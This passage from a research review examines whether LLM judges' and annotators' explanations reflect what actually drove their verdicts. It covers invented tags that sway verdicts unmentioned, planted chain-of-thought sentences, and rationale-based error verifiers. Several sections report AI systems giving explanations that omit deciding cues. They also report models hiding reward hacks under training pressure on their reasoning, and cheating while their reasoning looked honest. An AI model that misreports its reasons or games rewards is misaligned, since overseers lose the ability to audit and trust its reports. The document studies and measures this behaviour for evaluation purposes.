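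After the two texts, the prompt contained a sentence about each, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)." The researchers had made these tags up. They covered six subjects:

- source (a human, a human expert, an LLM or unknown)
- date (1950 or 2025)
- the author's education
- the author's age
- the author's gender
- the author's ethnicity

Each judge saw every pair twice, with only the tags swapped the second time. The temperature was zero, so a change in verdict should come from the tags rather than from random sampling.

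The study reports two measures. The verdict shift is how often the judge picks the first text under one arrangement of the tags, minus how often it does so after the swap. The subtraction cancels out any preference for the first position. Cue acknowledgement is the percentage of all the judge's explanations that mention the tag.

On ELI5, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted 30 points towards "new" answers and Llama 3 70B's shifted 37 points, but neither model's explanations ever mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B's verdicts shifted 32 points, and 57% of its explanations mentioned the dates. Gemma 3 27B's verdicts shifted 37 points, and 46% of its explanations mentioned them.

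The table gives the results for the stories. Each cell shows the verdict shift in percentage points, then the percentage of explanations that mention the tag.

| Judge | New over old | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
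| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift means that the invented date decided its verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories, but none of its 200 explanations mentioned a date.

In their method section, Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but the figures they publish are net differences. If 40 of 100 verdicts flip towards "new" and 10 flip towards "old", the published shift is 30 points, although 50 verdicts changed. The published figure is therefore a minimum for the share of verdicts that flipped. This matters for gender, where the shifts were small and went in both directions. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges were effectively insensitive to gender. The figures show that no judge consistently favoured men or women, but a shift near zero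 could also result from flips that cancelled out.

The smaller shifts are uncertain as well. If verdicts flip on a share d of the pairs, the formula used earlier for comparing two prompts gives the shift a standard error of about √(d / 100). On ELI5, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted 6 points towards answers tagged as human. If exactly six verdicts flipped, all towards the human tag, the 95% margin is about ±5 points and the shift is just distinguishable from zero. If 15 flipped, some in each direction, the margin is about ±8 points and the shift is not distinguishable from zero. Shifts of 30 or 70 points are too large for sampling error to explain.

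### How to read the acknowledgement rate

A judge can have a low acknowledgement rate and still explain its verdicts faithfully, because a faithful explanation need not mention a tag that didn't affect the verdict. If GPT-4o's verdict depended on the date in 30 of 100 pairs, for example, it would need to mention the date only for those pairs, so its rate could be as low as 30%. A judge that ignored the tags altogether could faithfully have a rate of zero, although Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that an ideal judge would combine a low shift with a moderate or high acknowledgement rate.

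This doesn't change the conclusion for GPT-4o. At least 30 of its verdicts depended on the date, but none of its explanations mentioned the date, so the explanations for those pairs left out a deciding factor.

Qwen3's 57% is harder to interpret. It means that 114 of 200 explanations mention the date and 86 don't. A shift of 32 points requires at least 32 pairs with changed verdicts, or 64 explanations. It's possible that all 64 mention the date or that none do. Distinguishing these cases would require a separate acknowledgement rate for the pairs whose verdict flipped.

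How often Qwen3 mentions an author's ethnicity may not reflect how much ethnicity influences its verdicts. It mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Gemma 3 mentioned ethnicity in 25%, and its verdicts shifted by zero points. Both models seem to repeat what the prompt contains, whether or not it had much effect on the verdict.

Even so, an auditor who read a dozen of Qwen3's explanations would have seen that dates kept coming up and could have removed the dates from the prompt. The same auditor would probably have missed the problem on the stories, where Qwen3 still shifted by 29 points but mentioned the dates only 5% of the time. A team that finds a judge's explanations informative on one dataset shouldn't assume they will be informative on the next.

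It is also debatable whether all of these tags are irrelevant. The ELI5 prompt asked for the better answer on correctness and clarity, and an expert's answer is more likely to be correct than a stranger's. GPT-4o shifted 18 points for "expert" and 7 points for "human", each against "unknown source", and a person who couldn't judge the science might do the same. A date of 1950 could count against an explanation of genetics, though it is a poor reason to reject a story. The study didn't compare the verdicts with human ones, so it doesn't show that the tags made the verdicts less accurate. But if the tags were legitimate evidence, a judge had good reason to cite them, so leaving them out of the stated reasoning is harder to justify.

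### The verdict comes before the reason

Marioriyad and colleagues write about their judges' chain of thought, but they prompt the judges for a JSON object with two fields, "selected_response" and then "reason". Judges that fill in the fields in that order write their rationales after they have chosen a response.

These rationales described the causes of the verdicts badly. That is still a useful finding, because many grading tools collect explanations in this order.

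The experiment can't show what would happen if the reason came first. The judge might mention the date, since it would not yet have settled on a choice. It might also find the "new" text clearer without considering the date, like the judge in the worked example. Or it might compare the two texts more carefully and rely less on the tags. Swapping the two fields in the prompt would test all of this with almost no extra work.

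Anthropic's 2025 results suggest that writing the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that it produced the answer. The models wrote their chain of thought before answering and still seldom acknowledged the hints to the solution they had been given. However, they were answering questions, not grading other people's texts. The six judges in the 2026 study are all older chat models, and the shifts could be quite different in size in current models.

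*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had earlier tested the source and date tags on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same prompt. Neither model mentioned a tag in any of its explanations. GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it carried the newer date and 42% when it carried the older one. The worked example uses these percentages. GPT-4o's date results on both datasets are identical to those in the later paper, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

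Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on the stories shifted by 22 points towards the ones tagged as human. The model can reason before it answers, so it may have used the tags in a chain of thought that the researchers didn't examine.

### Labels on summaries of equal quality

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) removed differences in quality as far as they could. For most of their tests, one LLM wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document. Two people compared 100 such pairs, and one called 94 a tie while the other called 92 a tie. Any strong preference between the summaries must therefore come from something other than their quality.

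Five small open-weight judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. The prompt said that an LLM wrote one summary and that a traditional program produced the other by extracting sentences from the document. Another condition swapped these labels. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 under the simplest prompt.

| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled "LLM" | Summary 2 labelled "LLM" |
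|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

Tapwal and colleagues describe this as judges following the labels, which fits the middle column but not the last. A judge that favoured the "LLM" label should have switched to summary 2 when the label moved there. The verdict shift between the last two columns is 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three. Both arrangements of these labels pushed every judge towards summary 1. The labels may strengthen a preference for whichever summary the prompt calls the first, or the tables may not record the sides consistently. Either way, the result shows these judges are fragile, but it isn't good evidence that they followed the labels.

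The tests of the explanations are more useful. Tapwal and colleagues looked at pairs where misleading labels hadn't changed the verdict. They used text embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, to check whether each explanation was closer to a description of the favoured label or of its opposite. About 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's leaned towards the favoured label, compared with at most about 10% for each of the other three judges. So a label can affect how a judge describes a text even when it doesn't affect the verdict. The paper acknowledges that the scoring depends on the choice of embedding model.

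They also padded one of the two summaries with redundant text. Under the simplest prompt, this shifted 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding. Someone reading an explanation that calls a summary detailed can't easily tell that the extra detail is repetition.

#### Evidence before the verdict

The paper's remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge commit to its evidence first:

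1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It quotes the passage that supports each note and gives no verdict.
2. The notes are then fixed, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores add up to a verdict, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

With this method, the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie when they saw no labels, and these rates barely changed when they saw true or false ones. In a different test, the judges saw false labels and then the true ones. They changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with the simplest prompt, compared with 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

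Most of this stability comes from answering "tie", which is correct here, but a judge that always answered "tie" would look even more stable and be useless. These results don't show whether the method can still pick the better summary when there is one. The method also changes several things at once, including the order, the quotations and the scoring, so the improvement can't be credited to the order alone.

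The paper compares its remedy with a "structured chain-of-thought" prompt, which did worse than the simplest prompt in the padding test. As printed, the structured prompt lists the four criteria and asks for a verdict followed by an explanation. It doesn't make the judge reason first, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes judges easier to mislead. The paper's judges found ties in 71% to 84% of pairs when the prompt had no labels, and in no more than 22% when it included true or false labels, so listing the criteria evidently didn't stop the labels from affecting the verdicts.

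Tapwal and colleagues use what they call cue invariance as their target. If C is a label that should be irrelevant, then

p(verdict | texts, C) = p(verdict | texts)

and the measurable features of the explanation should also stay the same on average when C changes. They call this necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. It is certainly a good property for a judge to have, but it is not quite a test of faithfulness. A judge that wrote "I chose the newer answer because it is newer" would violate the equation while being completely open about it. A judge that always preferred the longer summary and praised its style would satisfy the equation for every source label while misreporting its reasons. A user who only wants stable verdicts can aim for cue invariance and ignore the explanations. A user who wants to audit the verdicts by reading needs the explanations to mention whatever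 the judge relied on.

### Planting a thought and asking about it afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, combined an editing test with a follow-up question. They used three open-weight reasoning models and 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each request had one item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists.

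The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. A "plausible" sentence gave a mild reason to leave Einstein out, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. An "extreme" one said to avoid Einstein out of hatred for humans. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. An answer counted as disclosure only if it presented the gist of the planted reason as the model's own.

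| Model | Item still in the list, plausible reason | Item still in the list, extreme reason | Disclosed, plausible reason | Disclosed, extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Without a sentence planted in the chain of thought, every model included the item more than 99% of the time. The chain of thought therefore clearly influenced the answer, rather than just explaining a decision the model had already made. When the same instruction was in the user's prompt, the model attributed the omission to the user, but when it was planted in the chain of thought, the model wrote "I should avoid" the item.

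The follow-up answers were much less informative. Models typically said they had wanted a diversity of fields, or had favoured scientists who worked mostly in the twentieth century. Losing access to the planted text doesn't seem to be the only reason, since one of the disclosures the paper prints refers to an instruction in the model's private "think" section.

Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. The paper reports 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every answer with a planted sentence. That total would include answers that still listed the item, where the model had no omission to explain. If none of those answers counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons among the lists that omitted the item would be 35.3% / (1 − 0.436) ≈ 63%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%.

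The extreme reasons may be a special case, however. Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, and that training alone may keep a model from repeating such a sentence. The plausible reasons are closer to what an annotator would see in practice, but the models differ too much on those for a general rate to be meaningful. Hao and colleagues also report that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during the invented explanations partly matched patterns linked to flattery and dishonesty. The reported correlations are the strongest across the 50 requests, so they overstate the typical match.

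These questions ask for opinions, not labels under a codebook, and the planted sentences came from outside the model. The result still matters for anyone who labels a dataset first and asks for explanations later in a separate call. Asking later keeps the request from influencing the labels, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model arrived at the label, even if the model reasoned before labeling. When the original chain of thought is available, an auditor should read that instead.

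### Training that rewards good-looking reasons

Training that rewards or penalises a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less faithful. Google found an example in one of its own training runs that did this directly, and measured how openly the model used reward hacks, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

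Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the signs in its solutions are a fair measure of how many it took later.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The true number of shortcuts would have risen by a quarter, and the number of unmentioned ones would have quadrupled. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would instead report a fall of about 10%, or 61% if they counted suspicious words. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

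The same thing could happen to an LLM judge. Suppose a team trains one with the reward

reward = score for the verdict + w × score for the explanation

where w is the weight on the explanation, and a person or another model gives the explanation a high score if it cites the rubric and sounds fair. The judge currently relies on a tag that identifies experts, and its explanations say so. It can improve its explanation score by ignoring the tag, or by continuing to use the tag and writing about clarity instead. The grader sees only the text, so both earn the same. If the people who supplied the reference verdicts also favoured experts, using the tag raises the first score too, and the most rewarding policy is to use it silently.

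Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody scores it directly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), researchers trained open-weight models on tasks that they could cheat on. Some training runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. In those runs, the model learned to cheat while its chain of thought described solving the problem properly. This may be because the original model would have written an honest-looking solution, so the penalty kept the reasoning looking honest while the reward changed what the model did.

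Users who never train a model can create a milder version of the problem when they choose one. On the ELI5 answers, GPT-4o and Qwen3 relied on the invented dates to about the same extent, but GPT-4o's explanations discussed only the quality of the answers, while Qwen3's repeatedly mentioned the irrelevant dates. A team that compared the explanations would probably prefer GPT-4o and reject the judge whose explanations revealed its reliance on the dates. It is safer to choose a judge by its agreement with reference labels and by how little its verdicts change when irrelevant details do, without considering how appealing its explanations are.

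## Predicting wrong labels from reasoning, repeated runs and stated confidence

A rationale can help predict which labels are wrong even if it misdescribes how the model chose them. In an experiment on transcripts of mathematics lessons, a program that only counted the words in each rationale predicted whether the label was correct with 81% accuracy. Disagreement between repeated runs is a simpler warning sign, but it misses most errors because models repeat them from run to run. The model's stated confidence is another simple sign, but asking for it can change the labels.

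### Rationales for labels of classroom talk

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers said in 63 transcripts. The codebook defines six "talk moves":

- keeping everyone together, such as "Did you hear what he said?"
- getting students to relate to another's ideas, such as "Do you agree or disagree with him?"
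- restating, which means repeating a student's words exactly
- revoicing, which means repeating them with additions or changes
- pressing for accuracy, such as "What is 6 times 6?"
- pressing for reasoning, such as "Can you explain why?"

The prompt gave the definitions without examples and asked for a concise explanation whenever the model found a move. This produced 30,300 labels with rationales. Trained mathematics educators had already labelled the same lessons and agreed with a kappa above 0.90, so the reference labels are unusually good.

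The researchers then built a verifier, a separate classifier that predicts whether a given label is correct:

1. They marked each model's label as correct or wrong by comparing it with the educators' label.
2. They turned each rationale into a list of word counts, giving less weight to words that appear in many rationales. The list covers 3,227 words and ignores their order.
3. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, to predict from these counts whether the label was correct. They used 24,190 labels for training and 6,110 for testing.

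No transcript supplied labels to both sets. Otherwise, the verifier might have matched one model's rationale to another's for the same utterance and reused what it had learned about whether the label was right.

On the test set, the verifier had an accuracy of 81.1%, precision of 0.807 and recall of 0.854. The published margin of ±0.009 on its F1 score matches what 6,110 independent labels would give. But these labels come from about a dozen lessons, and up to four labels concern the same utterance, so the real margin must be wider.

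### What the verifier saves per 1,000 labels

Precision is the share of items classified as positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positive items that the classifier finds. The abstract describes the reported recall as the share of wrong labels detected, but the results section describes it as the share of correct labels kept. I will use the second interpretation, which fits the name of the predicted variable, "IsCorrect".

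These three figures are enough to work out the rest. Let c be the share of labels that are correct. The verifier wrongly flags 0.146c of all labels. A precision of 0.807 means that it accepts 0.193 / 0.807 ≈ 0.239 wrong labels for every correct one, or 0.239 × 0.854c ≈ 0.204c in total. Its mistakes make up 18.9% of all labels, so

0.146c + 0.204c = 0.189, which gives c ≈ 0.54

| Per 1,000 labels | Verifier accepts | Verifier flags | Total |
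|---|---|---|---|
| Label is correct | 461 | 79 | 540 |
| Label is wrong | 110 | 350 | 460 |
| Total | 571 | 429 | 1,000 |

Keeping only the accepted labels would cut the share of wrong labels from 46% to 19%. If people instead reviewed all 429 flagged labels and corrected every mistake, 110 errors would remain, compared with about 263 if they reviewed 429 labels chosen at random.

This saves work, but people would still have to read 43% of the labels, and 11% of all labels would remain wrong. If they had time to check only 100 labels, they could expect to find about 82 errors by choosing from the flagged ones, compared with 46 in a random sample.

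The verifier also cannot detect missed moves, because the models wrote a rationale only when they found a move. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) had tested the same four models on the same transcripts. Given only definitions, the models missed between 75% and 92% of the utterances in which a teacher kept everyone together. A project that counted these moves would therefore also need to check a sample of the unlabelled utterances.

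### Words that go with errors

Ahtisham and colleagues also used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as causation and uncertainty. Rationales for wrong labels were five times as likely to contain hedging words like "might" and "could", and twice as likely to contain words like "think" and "realize". Rationales for correct labels contained more causal words, such as "because". Contrasting words, such as "but" and "however", were about equally common in both.

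Correct labels also came with shorter rationales for most moves. The exception was getting students to relate to another's ideas, where a good rationale has to describe a teacher and two students.

Causal words were too rare to help a reviewer much in spotting wrong labels. They appeared 0.18 times per 100 words in rationales for correct labels and 0.12 times in rationales for wrong ones. If a rationale has 20 words, that is about one causal word in every 28 rationales for correct labels and one in every 42 for wrong labels, so almost all rationales of both kinds contain none.

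The hedges may not express the model's doubt about its label. In the paper's example of a wrong label, Gemini's rationale was that the teacher had reworded a student's question to make clear that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Ahtisham and colleagues read "might not be" as leaked uncertainty, but the doubt is about the volume of a floating object. A program that counts words can't tell the difference. Hedges like this one could still predict errors if the models do worse when a class is discussing something tentatively, but that pattern might not hold in another subject. (The sentence also contains "because", which is supposed to be a good sign.)

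Hedges can also be much more common in rationales for wrong labels and still be a weak signal of error. If 5% of rationales for wrong labels contain a hedge and 1% of those for correct labels do, the ratio is five to one, but 95% of the errors have no hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when models answered questions. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so about three quarters of the errors had none. The study also reports an AUROC of 0.56 for hedging. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

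Words that describe the utterance look more useful. For restating, "verbatim" and "exactly" were associated with correct labels, and "clarify" and "rephrase" with wrong ones. One rationale for a wrong "restating" label describes the teacher as "changing the words", which is the codebook's definition of revoicing. Anyone who knew the codebook could see the mismatch and probably supply the right label.

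This also explains how a rationale can predict an error without being faithful. Suppose the model chose "restating" only because the teacher's sentence was short. The rationale wouldn't mention that, so it would be unfaithful. But the model would still have to justify the label from what the teacher said, and if the teacher had changed the student's words, an accurate description would contradict the label. The rationale would then contain evidence about whether the label fits the utterance, however the model chose it.

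### Whether the verifier only knows which labels are unreliable

The verifier may be predicting errors from the label rather than from the reasons given for it. A rationale usually reveals its label, since "repeats" suggests restating and "classmate" suggests relating to another's ideas. Some of these labels are wrong much more often than others, so a verifier could identify the label from the rationale, accept the reliable kinds and flag the rest.

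A second verifier trained on the label alone would show how much the rationales help, but the paper doesn't report one. The baselines that the random forest beat were other classifiers trained on the same rationales.

In Vanacore and Kizilcec's results, 63% of the "pressing for accuracy" labels were correct, averaged over the four models, compared with 16% of the "pressing for reasoning" labels. Error rates like these can be used to estimate roughly how well a simple rule would do if it accepted every label of a kind that is usually right and flagged all the others. If 54% of all labels are correct, the rule would be right at most about 67% of the time, whatever the mix of the six kinds. The verifier was right 81% of the time, so it probably learned more than which kinds of label are usually wrong.

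Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each label, which gives a cleaner test because the label itself can't improve a verifier's predictions. The paper reports the verifiers' F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. The table compares it with the F1 of accepting every label, calculated from Vanacore and Kizilcec's error rates.

| Label | Share correct | F1 if every label is accepted | F1 of the separate verifier |
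|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing for accuracy | 63% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Restating | 52% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Pressing for reasoning | 16% | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Relating to another's ideas | 54% | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The rationales seem to add information on the first three labels. The score of 0.48 for pressing for reasoning is low, but it is still a clear improvement because so few of these labels are correct. The low score also supports treating "correct" as the positive class. If "wrong" were the positive class, flagging every one of these labels would score about 0.91, and a trained verifier would be unlikely to score as low as 0.48.

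On relating to another's ideas, the verifier did worse than accepting every label, unless fewer than about 30% of those labels were correct in this experiment. Accuracy could have been that low, because Vanacore and Kizilcec's prompt didn't ask for rationales, and Atreja and colleagues found that asking for them can change the labels a good deal. For the same reason, these estimates can't replace a proper label-only test.

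The single verifier for all six labels did much worse on this label, with an F1 of 0.15. It most likely rejected nearly all the correct uses of it. A researcher who kept only the labels it accepted would conclude that teachers almost never ask students to respond to each other. Filtering can therefore bias a study's main finding even when it raises overall accuracy.

*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) made a similar check for models that answer questions about images. Longer chains of thought predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.686 over all answers and 0.776 among "yes" answers only. Combining "yes" and "no" answers had hidden part of the signal, so evaluating them separately can also make a verifier look better.

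### Adding the input and the label's probability

A verifier doesn't have to rely on the rationale. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, built one that also uses the text being labelled and the model's probabilities. According to Megagon, the company whose researchers worked on it, the verifier uses 150 features:

- 70 describe the input, such as its readability and how predictable its wording is.
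- 7 describe the label, such as the model's probability for it and how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives.
- 73 describe the explanation, such as whether it contains enough information to support the label and whether someone could predict the label from it.

People review the labels with the lowest scores, and may also see the model's explanation. A project can therefore decide how many labels to review and choose the least reliable ones.

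The full verifier identified wrong labels better than the model's probabilities did alone. Megagon takes this as evidence that both the input and the explanation contain useful signals, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. If long or unusual texts are hard to label, the 70 input features could account for much of the improvement. Comparing the full verifier with a version that lacks only the 73 explanation features would show what the explanations add.

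The input features have another advantage with reasoning models, because reasoning doesn't change these features but often pushes the model's probability for its label close to 1.

### Running the model again

Training a verifier takes a lot of reference labels. Ahtisham and colleagues had human labels for roughly 8,000 utterances in their training set. A team with that many labels could also train an ordinary classifier to label the utterances directly, and the paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

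Running the model several times takes no training. If the errors are random, a majority vote should remove many of them, and disagreement between runs should show where the rest are.

Frohn tested majority voting on the 2,100 Khan Academy scores described earlier, using four models with reasoning off or set to the minimum. The table shows kappa with the human scores.

| Model | One run | Three runs | Five runs | Seven runs |
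|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.766 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.720 |

Voting over seven runs cost about seven times as much as a single run and raised kappa by 0.007 to 0.013, but the trend was not statistically significant. Each model's labels varied too little between runs for voting to help, with kappas between runs of 0.886 to 0.969.

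Frohn cites a similar result from Xue and colleagues, who also worked on grading. Five runs of one model improved agreement with human scores by less than 1%. Combining five different models helped more, presumably because they don't all misread a rubric in the same way.

These experiments measured whether voting improves the scores, which leaves open whether disagreement could at least show reviewers where to look. Frohn's figures allow an estimate. Each score is a yes or a no, so when two runs disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. On average, half of the disagreements therefore expose an error in the first run. If chance agreement is about the same in both comparisons, it cancels out, and the share of the first run's errors that a second run exposes is

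(1 − κ between runs) / (2 × (1 − κ with humans))

For GPT-5.4, a second run would expose 0.058 / (2 × 0.299) ≈ 10% of the errors, compared with about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 23% for GPT-5.4 Nano. If chance agreement is 50%, about 150 of 1,000 GPT-5.4 scores would be wrong, and the two runs would disagree on about 29. Checking those 29 would correct 14 or 15 errors and leave the other 135 or so, where the model made the same mistake twice. Disagreement is a good reason to check a label, since about half of the flagged scores are wrong, but getting the same label twice is only weak evidence that it is correct.

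Consistency is also a weak guide to which models are accurate. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) had nine models rate posts for evidence that an AI system had schemed, meaning it had covertly pursued aims its users didn't share. All nine agreed closely with their own earlier ratings, with weighted kappas from 0.81 to 0.98. Their agreement with two expert reviewers ranged from only "fair" (below 0.41) to 0.77. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the most accurate, but another team couldn't have assumed it would be.

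Making labels more consistent can make them less accurate. Researchers often set the temperature to zero so that others can reproduce their labels. In Frohn's experiment, this lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's kappa from 0.750 to 0.564 and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.756 to 0.668, while the two larger models hardly changed. It isn't clear why, so the result needs replicating, but it is a good reason to validate labels at the temperature that will be used for the final dataset.

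### Changing the task design

Changing the prompt is a harder test of a label than repeating the same run, where only chance varies. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech, using 12 task designs that a researcher could reasonably have chosen. The designs varied in whether the model labelled the two categories together (in either order) or separately, whether it received tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether it reported its confidence. The definitions stayed the same, and each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

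The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design, 0.76 between designs and 0.54 with the human majority. With the formula above, these medians suggest that a second run of the same design would expose about 10% of a typical model's errors, and a second design about 26%. The second figure is rougher, because two designs may not be equally accurate. Still, an extra run seems to reveal more than twice as many errors when it uses a different design.

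About three quarters of the errors would remain after the change of design. An "error" here is a label that differs from the human majority's. That is a shaky standard for offensive language, and some of these labels may be defensible readings of the definition.

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech also varied, from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and design. For offensive language, a standard calculation based on 3,000 tweets gives a margin of error of ±1.5 percentage points. Including the variation from the choice of model and design raises it to ±12.8 points. Labelling more tweets would reduce the sampling error but not this variation.

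People are also sensitive to task design. Reiter and colleagues compared the models with human raters who had labelled the same tweets under five designs. The models' totals varied 1.4 times as much as the raters' for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. These ratios are approximate because the sets of designs weren't identical. Labelling both categories together made people mark fewer tweets as offensive but made the models mark more, so a pilot study with human annotators can't replace testing the model.

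### Asking how confident the model is

The easiest warning sign to collect is the confidence that the model states with its label. Reiter and colleagues found that asking for this confidence changed the labels. On average, it raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labelled as hate speech by 1.0. The format also affected stated confidence, which fell by an average of 6.6 points for offensive language when tweets came in groups of six.

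They sorted the labels into ten bins by stated confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with how often its labels agreed with a reference. The average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of labels, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 600 labels and 60% on 400, and people agree with 75% of the first group and 55% of the second. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

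The error was 0.05 to 0.06 when measured against the same model's labels under another design. It was higher against the human majority, at 0.11 for hate speech and 0.16 for offensive language. The number was therefore a better estimate of whether the model would give the same label again than of whether people would agree with that label.

Reiter and colleagues rightly conclude that filtering out low-confidence labels can't replace a comparison of task designs, but their figures don't show that such filtering is useless. Calibration error measures whether 90% confidence means 90% agreement. A reviewer with limited time only needs wrong labels to have lower confidence than right ones. A model that gave 95% confidence for every correct label and 90% for every wrong one could be badly calibrated and still separate them perfectly.

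Stated confidence did seem to help predict wrong labels in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), where seven models classified 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests from a drug-research database. No more than 5% of the high-confidence labels disagreed with the reference, compared with 33% of Claude's medium-confidence labels and all of GPT-OSS 20B's. The medium-confidence groups may have been small, and the references were "silver" labels, which are less reliable than a careful expert's. Classifying a laboratory test is also a more factual task than deciding whether a tweet is offensive, which may be why confidence predicted errors better there.

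### What to validate on a new task

None of these warning signs has an error rate that transfers to a new project. The words that identify a bad "restating" label won't identify bad labels in a codebook for contracts or tweets, so a verifier based on rationales needs new training data and a new test. The test items should come from documents that supplied no training data. The verifier should also outperform both a rule that accepts every label and one that uses only the label.

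Improving the labels is worth trying before predicting which ones are wrong. When Vanacore and Kizilcec added all the examples from the human coders' manual to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.57. A verifier trained on the old labels would then need retesting, because the remaining errors might differ from the old ones.

The labels in the test must come from the same prompt as those in the final dataset, including any request for reasons or confidence. A project that collects its rationales in a separate call has to test whether those rationales still predict errors.

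Reviewers should also check a random sample of the labels that the verifier accepted. If 19% of those are wrong, as in the classroom example, a sample of 200 would estimate the error rate to within about 5.5 percentage points. Breaking the sample down by label would show whether the verifier is discarding most of one category, although 200 items may be too few for the rarer categories.

The random forest needs to be tested again when the annotating model changes. Its F1 was above 0.85 on labels from GPT-5 and o3 but only 0.75 on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose rationales for wrong labels read more like its rationales for correct ones. Ahtisham and colleagues expect this similarity to become more common as models write more fluently.

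## Having a second model read the reasoning

A model that checks another model's answers often does worse when it can read the reasoning behind them, because the reasoning persuades it to accept wrong answers. Stronger models are harder to persuade, but polished reasoning from a strong model misleads them too. A capable reviewer does much better when it has to answer a specific question that it can answer from the case itself. Models that exchange labels and reasons can improve each other's labels, but their final agreement is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

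### Reviewing a label and its rationale

One model labels an item and explains the label. A second model receives the codebook, the item, the label and the explanation, then accepts, rejects or changes the label. Unlike a trained verifier, the second model needs no labelled examples. It can also compare the explanation with the codebook, so it might catch mistakes such as the "restating" label whose explanation described revoicing.

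The explanation supports only one label, so a second model that reads it may accept a wrong label more readily than if it were given only the item and the label.

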